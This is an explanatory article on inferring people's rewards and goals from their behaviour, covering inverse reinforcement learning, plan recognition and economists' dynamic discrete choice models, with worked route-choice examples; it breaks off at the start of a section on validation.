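# Inferring people's rewards and goals from their behaviour, and machines that show their own intent

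## What it means to infer a reward or a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a record of what a person did. A reward function is a rule that scores how good each situation or action is for that person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Plan recognition is an older, narrower task related to IRL, in which an observer sees part of a course of action and infers which goal it serves.

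Suppose a person is walking across a workshop that they share with a mobile robot. The robot has to estimate, early enough to keep out of the way, whether the person is heading for the workbench or the door. The person also has to work out where the robot is going, and each has only the other's movements to go on. The mathematics of this inference is the same for both. A robot can also use it in reverse, choosing movements that make its own goal easy to infer, which researchers call legibility.

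### The Markov decision process

Most work on the problem starts by assuming that the person is solving a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a model of someone making one choice after another. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular framework by far. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states. If squares cover the workshop floor, a state is the square where the person stands.
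- A, the set of actions: a step ahead, back, left or right.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition probabilities: the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. On a dry floor people go where they step, so T is 1 for one square and 0 for all the others.
- R(s, a), the reward function. For someone walking to the workbench, let each step cost 1 and let the walk end on arrival.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future.

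Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone, or on the state the action leads to as well.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and its discounted return is the sum of its rewards, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The value function V^π(s) is the return a person can expect from state s by following policy π. The Q function, Q^π(s, a), is the return they can expect if they take action a first and follow π afterwards. Without the superscript, V and Q stand for the values under the best possible policy, and the Bellman equation ties them together:

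V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, the best return from the current state comes from the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted later value. When γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, exactly one V satisfies the equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how repeated substitution from any starting guess converges on this V.

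Suppose the workbench is four squares ahead of the person and two to the left, and the door is four ahead and two to the right. We can set γ to 1 because the walk ends. For someone who wants the workbench, V is 0 at the workbench, −1 on the square beside it and −6 at the start. From the start, a step left or ahead has a Q of −6. A step right or back has a Q of −8, because the person wastes that step and needs another to undo it. For someone who wants the door, left and right are swapped.

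"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, the earlier history doesn't change the probability of the next state. The reward, too, may depend only on the present state and action. The modeller has to describe the state so that these conditions hold, which is easy to get wrong. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that the state has to contain everything the person needs for deciding how to continue. Memory, habitual plans and information the analyst cannot see can all break the Markov condition. For example, two people on the same square of the workshop will go opposite ways if one is carrying a part from the shelf and the other is still on the way to fetch it. Adding "carrying or not" to the state fixes this case but doubles the number of states, and after a few more such additions, solving the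 MDP takes a lot of computation.

### Choice with noise in it

A perfectly optimal person always takes the action with the highest Q. If an observer takes this assumption literally, a single mistake can make inference fail. Suppose a person walking to the workbench takes one step backwards. That step has probability zero for an optimal walker headed there, so the observer must rule out the workbench for good. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economic data, where different people in the same observed state make different choices, which a deterministic rule cannot explain.

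The usual repair is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimality. Economists often use β for the discount factor instead. The probability of each choice depends only on differences in Q between actions, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a state changes nothing. Doubling every reward while halving β also leaves behaviour unchanged.

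A commuter with three routes to work makes a convenient example. Route A takes 10 minutes along a main road, route B takes 12 through back streets, and route C takes 15 through a park. One candidate reward counts only time, at −1 per minute. Another also counts the main road as badly as four extra minutes. With β at 0.5 per minute, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Route | Value, time only | Probability | Value, time and traffic | Probability |
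|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, main road | −10 | 69% | −14 | 23% |
| B, back streets | −12 | 25% | −12 | 63% |
| C, park | −15 | 6% | −15 | 14% |

Raise β to 2 and the commuter who cares only about time takes route A on 98% of days.

Researchers who use the same formula disagree about where the randomness comes from. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain it, the person optimises perfectly but also responds to influences on each option that the observer cannot see. If those influences have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the formula follows exactly. Machine-learning researchers more often derive the formula by adding a bonus for unpredictability to the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used ordinary optimal Q values in the formula, which amounts to treating the randomness as error.

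The mathematical difference is small. If the person's future choices will be noisy too, a consistent calculation replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a "soft" one, V(s) = (1/β) log Σ over a of exp(β Q(s, a)), which approaches the ordinary maximum as β grows. The difference in meaning is probably more important. The commuter who walked through the park may have made a mistake or had a reason. A good assistant would correct a mistake and leave alone a choice made for a reason, but it cannot tell which it was from the choice probabilities alone.

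### The inverse problem

Arora and Doshi define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrated trajectories, given a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function. In the basic version, the observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, and sees the trajectories without error.

The inferred reward also depends heavily on the behavioural model and the set of candidate rewards. The behavioural model is the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour, such as perfect optimality or the Boltzmann formula. Without such a rule, no reward can explain the behaviour. The candidate rewards are often all the weighted sums of some chosen features, R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …, where the φs are measurable quantities such as minutes and main roads, and the observer looks for the weights w.

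Suppose the commuter takes route B. That choice is about two and a half times as probable under the reward that counts traffic as under the one that counts only time. Ten independent trips along route B would raise the ratio to several thousand, but the ratio compares only these two candidate rewards. A commuter who likes a bakery in the back streets would make the same trips, and an observer who never thought of bakeries would become confident that the commuter cared about traffic.

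### Copying behaviour and recognising plans

Imitation learning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of state and action, as with any other labelled data, without inferring a reward or assuming that the actions were good. Rawat and Rust compare the difference between imitation learning and reward inference to the divide in economics between "reduced-form" models, which summarise behaviour, and "structural" models, which try to recover the preferences behind it.

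A copied policy and an inferred reward can give different predictions when conditions change. Suppose roadworks add five minutes to route B. A policy copied from the old record, with no travel times in its description of the state, still sends the traffic-averse commuter down route B on 63% of days. Using the reward that counts traffic, we predict 55% for the main road, 33% for the park and 12% for the back streets. Using the reward that counts only time, we predict 90% for the main road. An inferred reward therefore lets us predict behaviour in new conditions, but the prediction can be wrong if the reward is wrong.

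Plan recognition makes the same inference with a shorter list of candidates. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) defines it as identifying an agent's possible goals and plans from the actions observed so far. Many of its methods rely on a plan library, which lists the goals the agent might have and the steps that lead to each; one early library covered making pasta. In the workshop, the two candidate goals are the workbench and the door, and each amounts to a simple reward function that gives −1 for every step until the person gets there. With β at 1 per step, a first step to the left has a probability of 44% if the person wants the workbench and 6% if they want the door. A first step straight ahead has a probability of 44% either way, so the observer learns nothing from it. When a planner supplies such probabilities and the observer combines them by Bayes' rule,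 the method is called inverse planning.

The terminology is not settled. Abbeel and Ng's (2017) encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists plan recognition and intent recognition as synonyms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but in practice the tasks seem different. IRL usually searches a large space of rewards using many complete trajectories, while a plan recogniser has a partial trajectory, a few candidate goals and little time.

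Plan recognition researchers also distinguish "keyhole" recognition, where the person pays no attention to being watched, from "intended" recognition, where the person acts to be understood. A person and a robot sharing a space can shift from keyhole to intended recognition without either of them signalling the change.

### What the reward is for, and how exact it has to be

One reason to infer a person's reward is to predict what they will do in new situations. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that a reward transfers better than a policy, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the person's preferences stay the same. Their example is a car merging onto a congested freeway. Recorded merges can show how typical drivers trade speed against safety, and that trade-off should carry over to unrecorded traffic.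 The argument is good, but it assumes that the recovered reward is the right one. Rawat and Rust warn that a self-driving car with a reward learned in the city may fail on country roads if the learning procedure mixed up what drivers want with how city traffic moves.

Another reason to infer a reward is to help the person, and this can require knowing less about the reward. The workshop robot needs to know which of two places the person is walking to, but hardly anything about how much they dislike walking. A machine that takes over a task from an expert can also use an inexact reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features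 the algorithm already has.

The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is also meant to help people. Engineers at Google fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. For recommending routes, it matters little whether any single parameter means something.

Recovering the actual reward matters a great deal when the aim is to learn what someone values. Ramachandran and Amir call this the case where knowing the reward is "a goal by itself". Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation over time that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what would happen under other rates. They found that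 a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. That conclusion depends on the actual rate at which people trade one thing for another, so a reward that merely reproduces last year's purchases is not enough. Tran and colleagues likewise point out that a reward can match the paths travellers take without capturing their preferences, and that one that fits today's traffic need not give a credible forecast for a new toll.

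### Where the idea came from

Economists were inferring people's preferences from their choices long before robotics researchers were. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the one they bought. In the 1970s, Daniel McFadden allowed for random variation in a statistical model of one-off choices. John Rust extended that model to choices over time in a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. The state was an engine's mileage, and the action was to keep the engine or replace it. Rust used the maintenance records to estimate the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions sensible.

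In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman had asked in 1964 which cost functions, if any, make a given linear control system optimal. This question became the field of inverse optimal control.

Plan recognition developed separately in artificial intelligence. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) cites work from as early as 1978, when Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson published a paper on the subject. According to Goldman and colleagues in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013), Kautz and Allen's 1986 article framed the later discussion, treating the task as a logical problem of finding plans that cover the observed actions. Ramírez and Geffner later replaced the hand-written plan library with an ordinary planning program. They described plan recognition as planning in reverse, according to the thesis *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020). In psychology, Baker, Saxe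 and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand one another's actions by something like inverse planning.

The machine-learning version of the problem dates from a short 1998 paper by Russell, who had models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that Russell already recognised that a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set was large, so they added a rule of thumb for choosing from it, preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

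## Computing a reward function from recorded behaviour

Many rewards fit any record of behaviour, so every method needs a rule for picking one or a way of keeping several. Ng and Russell's preference for the widest margin was the first such rule in machine learning. Later methods replaced the rule but kept most of the other steps. A modeller chooses states, actions and features, obtains a transition model, chooses a behavioural model, fits the reward, and decides when to stop.

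### The procedure and its choices

The states and actions must be detailed enough to describe the choices being studied. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled taxi drivers in Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each move from a segment to the next. Most segments would have had little or no data for estimating a separate reward, so they used 22 weighted features instead, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. Each trip had its own destination, and so its own MDP, but they assumed that the same weights applied to every trip and pooled the data.

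A reward function with fewer features can be learned from less data. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of trajectories sufficient for learning grows only slightly faster than the number of features. If the features omit something the expert cares about, the resulting loss in the algorithm's performance is at most proportional to the largest error the omission causes in any state's reward. Ramachandran and Amir made the reward depend only on the state, because recorded behaviour usually gives little information about the value of individual actions, and a more complex reward function would fit noise.

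The transition model is easy to get for a road map, where turning into a street puts the car in that street. In other settings, the modeller can estimate it by counting how often each action led to each next state. However, the person's choices depend on what they believed their actions would lead to. Most methods assume that these beliefs match the real probabilities. Economists call this rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong assumption. Some newer methods do not use an explicit transition model, but a modeller still needs one to predict behaviour after the environment changes.

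A behavioural model that assumes perfect optimality keeps the mathematics simple. The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, but it usually makes fitting slower. An outer loop tries one reward after another, and an inner loop solves the whole MDP for each. Solving an MDP takes many sweeps of the Bellman equation, and one sweep can take on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. The outer loop stops when the fitted behaviour is close enough to the recorded behaviour, by whatever measure the method uses.

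### A cyclist with three routes

Suppose a cyclist has three routes to work and an app records 1,000 trips.

| Route | Minutes | Hills | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 547 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 122 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 331 |

Let the reward be −(w_t × minutes + w_h × hills), and let the cyclist follow the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. The logarithm of the ratio between two routes' probabilities then equals the difference between their rewards:

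log(547/331) ≈ 0.5 = w_h − 2w_t (A against C)

log(331/122) ≈ 1.0 = w_h − w_t (C against B)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w_t = 0.5, and substituting that back gives w_h = 1.5. One hill therefore counts as much as three minutes to this cyclist. This ratio is more reliable than either weight, because assuming β = 2 would halve both weights without changing their ratio.

Most real problems are harder. A city has more routes than anyone could list, and most of them never appear in the records, so their counts are zero and ratios that include them have no usable logarithm. Many choices also come in sequence, so the value of a turn depends on the turns after it.

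### Optimality inequalities and the widest margin

Ng and Russell began with the case where the observer knows the person's whole policy π and takes it to be optimal. Write the reward as a column of numbers R, one per state. Let P_π be the table of transition probabilities under π, and P_a the table for someone who takes action a everywhere. The value of following π is then (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell proved that π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

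(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

In words, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the observed action as under any other. Because the policy is already known, the matrix multiplying R is fixed, so the conditions are linear in R and the observer never has to solve an MDP.

A reward of zero in every state passes all of these tests. To choose a more useful reward, Ng and Russell looked for the one that maximises the gap in Q between the observed action and the next best one, summed over all states. The objective, as Cevher writes it in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, also subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. A cap on the size of any reward stops the gap from growing without limit. The result is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, though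 it has roughly one constraint for each state-action pair.

Suppose the cyclist always took route C. For C to be at least as good as A and B, a hill must be as bad as at least one extra minute of travel (from the comparison with B) and at most two (from the comparison with A). With the time weight held fixed, C's margin over the next-best route is widest at the midpoint, a minute and a half, but the recorded choices fit 1.1 or 1.9 equally well.

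The method does worse on the actual record, in which the cyclist uses all three routes. All three are optimal only if both weights are zero. Ziebart and colleagues raise this objection to margin methods in general, which have difficulty when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This often happens with real people.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives another procedure for recorded trajectories. The observer picks weights under which the recorded behaviour earns more reward than every policy found so far, solves the MDP for those weights to find another policy, and repeats.

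### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng turned this alternation into an algorithm with guarantees. They worked with the feature expectations of a policy, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the expected return is w · μ(π), the same weighted sum of these totals. A policy with the expert's feature expectations therefore earns the expert's return, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm looks for such a policy:

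1. Average the recorded trajectories to estimate the expert's feature expectations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, with total length at most 1, under which the expert beats the best policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is below a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the MDP for those weights, add the new policy and its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

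Finally, the learner mixes the policies on the list by choosing one at random at the start of each run, so that the average comes as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than k/((1 − γ)²ε²), where k is the number of features. They also gave a simpler version that replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric projection. This version converged slightly faster on a grid of 128 by 128 squares where actions failed 30% of the time.

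The cyclist's record averages 8.97 minutes and 0.575 hills. The projection version starts with a rider who always takes A, which takes 10 minutes and has no hills. The cyclist averages less time and more hills than that rider, so the first weights give hills a positive value, and the best route under them is B. The mixture of the two routes closest to the record takes A on 67% of days and B on 33%, averaging 9.02 minutes and 0.65 hills. This is within 0.1 of the record on the algorithm's measure of distance, so the algorithm stops if its tolerance is 0.1.

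Under the cyclist's true weights, the mixture's penalty is 5.49 per trip, compared with 5.35 for the cyclist, so the guarantee holds. But the mixture never includes C, which the cyclist takes on a third of days, and in the last weights computed, a hill counts as a minute and a half, half the true figure. The result is fine for a robot that has to ride to work about as well as the cyclist, but it would mislead a planner deciding whether to dig a tunnel.

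A policy that begins by choosing at random among several policies is also awkward to use. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) showed how to convert this mixture into a single policy that earns the same return.

### A probability for every reward

Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing any behaviour, and multiply it by the Boltzmann probability of each recorded action under that reward. Rescaling the products gives the posterior, the probability of each reward given those actions.

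Two candidate reward functions for the cyclist both have a time weight of 0.5, but the hill-averse one has a hill weight of 1.5 and the hill-neutral one has a hill weight of zero. Route A has a probability of 55% under the hill-averse reward and 12% under the hill-neutral one. Route B has probabilities of 12% and 55%, and route C has 33% under both. A trip on A therefore multiplies the odds of hill-aversion by about 4.5, a trip on B divides them by 4.5, and a trip on C leaves them unchanged. Starting from even odds, five trips on A, one on B and four on C raise the odds of hill-aversion to about 400 to 1.

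The prior can include outside knowledge about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, for problems where most states hardly matter. For a task with a goal, they suggest a prior concentrated at very low and very high rewards. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards therefore amounts to an assumption about what people tend to want.

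With many states, nobody can sum over the posterior directly, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, samples from it. At each step, it picks a random neighbour of the current reward and checks whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, a few rounds of updating are usually enough to make the policy optimal again. The algorithm then moves to the new reward with a probability that depends on how likely the two rewards are under the posterior. Over a long walk, it visits each reward about in proportion to its posterior probability. They also proved that a learner that has to act does best by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward.

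With Bayesian IRL, a user who sees a posterior spread across several rewards knows to collect more data, whereas a single best-fitting reward can hide the uncertainty. But Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple settings, such as small MDPs with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduced the computation by sampling values instead of rewards. Computing values from a reward requires solving an MDP, but computing the reward from values takes only one pass through the Bellman equation. The method scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and also worked on continuous ones.

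### Maximum entropy and the soft Bellman equation

Ziebart and colleagues kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the average features match, and changed the rule for choosing among the many ways of meeting it. They took the distribution over paths with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the requirement allows. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't supply. When actions have certain outcomes, the answer has a simple form:

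P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z

Here f is the path's feature totals and Z is the sum of the numerators over all paths. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

Listing every path is impossible on a real map, so the method works state by state. With β at 1, the Bellman equation with a soft maximum, called the soft Bellman equation, is

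V(s) = log Σ over a of exp(Q(s, a))

with Q computed from V as in the ordinary Bellman equation, and the policy is π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Each round of fitting then goes through these steps:

1. The backward pass starts from the destination, where V is 0, and applies the equation repeatedly to get V, Q and the policy everywhere else.
2. The forward pass puts all the probability on the starting state and follows the policy onwards, adding up how often the person should visit each state. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected feature counts.
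3. The update moves the weights in the direction of the gradient, which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones.

The weights that maximise the probability of the recorded behaviour also make the averages match, as Abbeel and Ng required.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the effect on a map where three equally good routes link two places. The driver first chooses between a direct road and one that later splits in two. In the backward pass, the split adds log 2 to the value of the road leading to it, because the driver can continue in two ways. The driver therefore takes that road with probability 2/3 and the direct one with probability 1/3. In the forward pass, this 2/3 divides equally at the split, so each route has probability 1/3.

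With the ordinary optimal Q values in Ramachandran and Amir's formula, the options at the first junction tie, so the direct road gets half the traffic and the other two routes get a quarter each, although all three are equally good. On the return trip the proportions would be different. Ziebart and colleagues reasonably count this as a defect, but their rule depends on what the modeller counts as a separate path. If the other two routes are only two lanes of the same street, drawing both lanes on the map doubles the traffic predicted for that street relative to the direct road.

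The soft equation also has a problem of its own, which is that V may have no finite value. In the earlier workshop example, each step has a reward of −1 and the person can go in four directions. On a large floor, each additional step multiplies the number of possible paths by nearly four but divides the weight of each path by only 2.7, so the sum over paths grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every reward is negative. Limiting the length of the walk prevents it, as does a β above about 1.4 or a discount factor below 1. With such a discount factor, *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) solves the soft equation by repeated substitution, as with the ordinary equation.

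### When actions have uncertain results

The 2008 method approximated the effect of chance by multiplying each path's weight by the probability of the random events along it. This makes gambles look attractive. For example, one road might always take the cyclist 10 minutes, while another crosses a railway and takes either 6 or 14 minutes with equal probability. At a time weight of 0.5 per minute, the two roads have the same average reward, but the 2008 formula gives the crossing 79% of the trips. The lucky 6-minute path has a very large weight, and the formula treats it almost as something the cyclist could choose.

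Ziebart's 2010 work fixed this with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices:

H = E[−Σ over t of γᵗ log π(a_t | s_t)]

Each choice may depend on the current state and the past, but not on the outcomes of later random events. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment. The backward pass now averages the values of the possible next states, rather than the exponentials of those values as in the 2008 method. The soft Bellman equation already does this, because Q contains the average value of the next state. It gives each of the cyclist's two roads a probability of 50%.

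Gleave and Toyer show where the reward comes from in this version. The task is to maximise causal entropy subject to the constraint that the expected features match the observed ones. The standard technique gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, which penalises violations of it. When they solve for the best policy with the multipliers fixed, they get the Boltzmann formula with soft Q values, in which the multipliers serve as the reward weights. The fitting then alternates between solving for the policy and taking one gradient step on the multipliers.

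This is a slightly odd way to arrive at a reward, because it doesn't assume that the person maximises anything. The weights are a by-product of matching averages, and they describe what the person wants only if the person actually chooses in this way.

### Fitting the cyclist's weights step by step

The gradient can recover the cyclist's weights without the log ratios. Both weights have a minus sign in front of them, so each weight should rise when the model predicts more of that weight's feature than the record contains, and fall when the model predicts less.

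Both weights start at zero. All routes then have equal reward, and the model predicts a third of the trips on each, averaging 8.33 minutes and 1 hill. The recorded trips average 8.97 minutes and 0.575 hills. The gradient is 8.33 − 8.97 = −0.64 for the time weight and 1 − 0.575 = +0.425 for the hill weight. With a step size of 0.5, w_t becomes −0.32 and w_h becomes 0.21. The hill weight has moved towards its true value of 1.5, but the time weight has moved away from its true value of 0.5 and, being negative, now rewards longer rides.

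The cyclist puts up with long rides to avoid hills. While the hill weight is zero, the model can explain all those trips on A only as a liking for long rides. Once the hill weight is positive, it explains some of them. At the new weights the model predicts A for 60% of trips and an average of 9.04 minutes, slightly more than the recorded average. The gradient for the time weight is now +0.07, so the weight starts to rise.

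After another small correction, both weights rise together, but slowly. The faster routes here are also hillier, so raising both weights at once barely changes the predictions. At this step size, the time weight takes several dozen steps to become positive and hundreds to settle near 0.5. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the likelihood, takes about three steps.

Later steps correct the wrong first step because the likelihood has a single peak. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this is true whenever each action's outcome is certain and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Stopping early, however, would leave the reward with the wrong sign on time, even though the averages would already look nearly right.

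### The same model in economics

Rust had derived the same equations in a different way in the 1980s. His model adds the hidden influences to the reward, making it R(s, a) + ε(a). When Harold Zurcher was deciding whether to replace a bus engine, the shock ε(a) might have reflected whether a mechanic was free that afternoon.

Independent Gumbel shocks with mean zero and scale 1 give the Boltzmann formula. They also make the average value of the best action log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), which is the soft maximum. Using that average as the next state's value in the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation. In general, the Gumbel scale corresponds to 1/β.

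The entropy bonus in Ziebart's method corresponds to the average hidden shock in Rust's model. Rawat and Rust show that when a person picks action a, the hidden shock for that action averages −log π(a | s). For the cyclist this is 0.6 on days when they take A and 2.1 on the rarer days when they take B, so they typically choose B only when something worth about four minutes of riding favours it. Averaged over all trips, the hidden shocks come to 0.95, which equals the entropy of the cyclist's choices. Ziebart's method treats this quantity as a bonus for unpredictability, while in Rust's model it is the benefit of responding to circumstances that the observer missed.

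The fitting procedures match too. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm maximizes the likelihood in an outer loop and solves the soft Bellman equation in an inner one, as the backward pass does. In 1993 the economists Hotz and Miller proposed a shortcut, which is to estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data and use their log ratios as differences in Q, as in the cyclist example. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer then has to solve only a few sets of linear equations, once, before searching for the weights. The resulting reward estimates are noisier, because errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into them.

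### Without a small, known MDP

Both passes need a list of all the states and their transition probabilities. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so its states can't all be listed, and often nobody has a formula for what happens when the arm touches something.

Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, replaces the passes with samples. As Rawat and Rust describe it, a neural network computes the reward, so nobody has to design features by hand. A second policy generates trajectories, and the method weights each one by its probability under the current reward divided by its probability under that policy. If the policy chose each of the cyclist's routes equally often while the current reward gave A a 55% probability, each sampled trip on A would count 1.64 times. The method uses the weighted samples in place of the expected feature counts. It also improves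 the sampling policy only a little between reward updates, so it doesn't have to solve the control problem fully each time.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon also published in 2016, trains a network called the discriminator to tell the expert's pairs of state and action from the learner's. The learner earns reward for pairs that the discriminator takes for the expert's. If the learner picks the cyclist's routes evenly, the ideal discriminator gives a trip on A a 62% chance of being the cyclist's and a trip on B 27%, so the learner shifts towards A. GAIL needs no formula for the transitions, only an environment or simulator to practise in. But when the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output is one half everywhere, so the learner has a good policy but the reward is the same for every pair.

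Adversarial IRL (AIRL), from Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, changes the discriminator so that it still contains a reward after training. Its output is exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f is a learned function and π is the learner's policy. This output also equals one half at the end of training, but only if f = log π. For the cyclist, f ends at −0.60 for A, −1.11 for C and −2.10 for B, and these values differ by the same amounts as the true rewards.

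When choices come in sequence, log π mixes the immediate reward with the value of the places an action leads to. AIRL therefore splits f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward and h the value of being in a state. Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if each action has a predictable outcome in a given state and both g and the true reward depend only on the state. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. The GAIL policy failed completely, but the robot was able to learn a new way of crawling using the reward from AIRL.

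Those conditions rarely hold for people, whose rewards usually depend on their actions as well as their situation. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serial fiction, who must pay or wait for each chapter. Readers can always quit, and the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. This let them separate the appeal of the current chapter from the prospect of later ones. The method cannot supply such a reference value, so researchers have to set it using what they know about the situation.

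### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Nested loops are still a practical problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lists three drawbacks: optimisation inside optimisation, rewards restricted to weighted sums, and results that change with the starting point and step size. Much recent work separates the loops, often starting from Hotz and Miller's shortcut.

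Rawat and Rust report that Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) keep the two stages but drop the transition model. They estimate the long-run totals from recorded transitions by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate for each state to be consistent with the estimate for the state that followed it. A further stage corrects for errors in the earlier ones. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) present GLADIUS, which trains one neural network for Q and another for the expected value of the next state, then subtracts the discounted expected value from Q to get the reward. They prove that training reaches the best solution, provided the networks can represent the true functions. Oğuz and Bray (2026) avoid the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation, and report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

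All of these methods need good data. Those that learn directly from recorded transitions still assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and Rawat and Rust warn that sparse records lead to noisy rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends causal entropy to large crowds, where each person's best action depends on what everyone else does, as in traffic. Its fitting procedure requires the policy to match both the crowd's overall distribution and the average features.

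Most of the flexible methods have also lacked error bars. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) supplies them. Because log π is itself a reward that reproduces the behaviour, an observer can estimate it by predicting actions from states, a routine machine-learning task. The method then turns log π into one definite reward by fixing the average reward under a reference policy to a known value in each state, such as zero for an outside option, and solving one more Bellman equation.

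Small errors in the predicted actions would normally bias the answer, but an added correction cancels most of the effect. This gives a valid confidence interval for quantities such as the return of a different policy, even when the estimates come from neural networks. The interval covers the uncertainty from having a limited number of trajectories, but it depends on the discount factor and the Boltzmann rule being correct. If the person chooses in some other way, more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

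## Checking whether the recovered reward is the right one

An observer can test a recovered reward in three ways, each harder to pass than the one before:

- Held-out prediction: predict trips that the fitting procedure never saw, in the same environment.
- Transfer: predict what the same people do after the environment changes, for instance when a road closes.
- Preference matching: compare the reward with what the people actually want.

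The two best-known studies of route choice rely almost entirely on held-out prediction, which needs nothing except more data of the same kind.

### Predicting trips kept out of the fit

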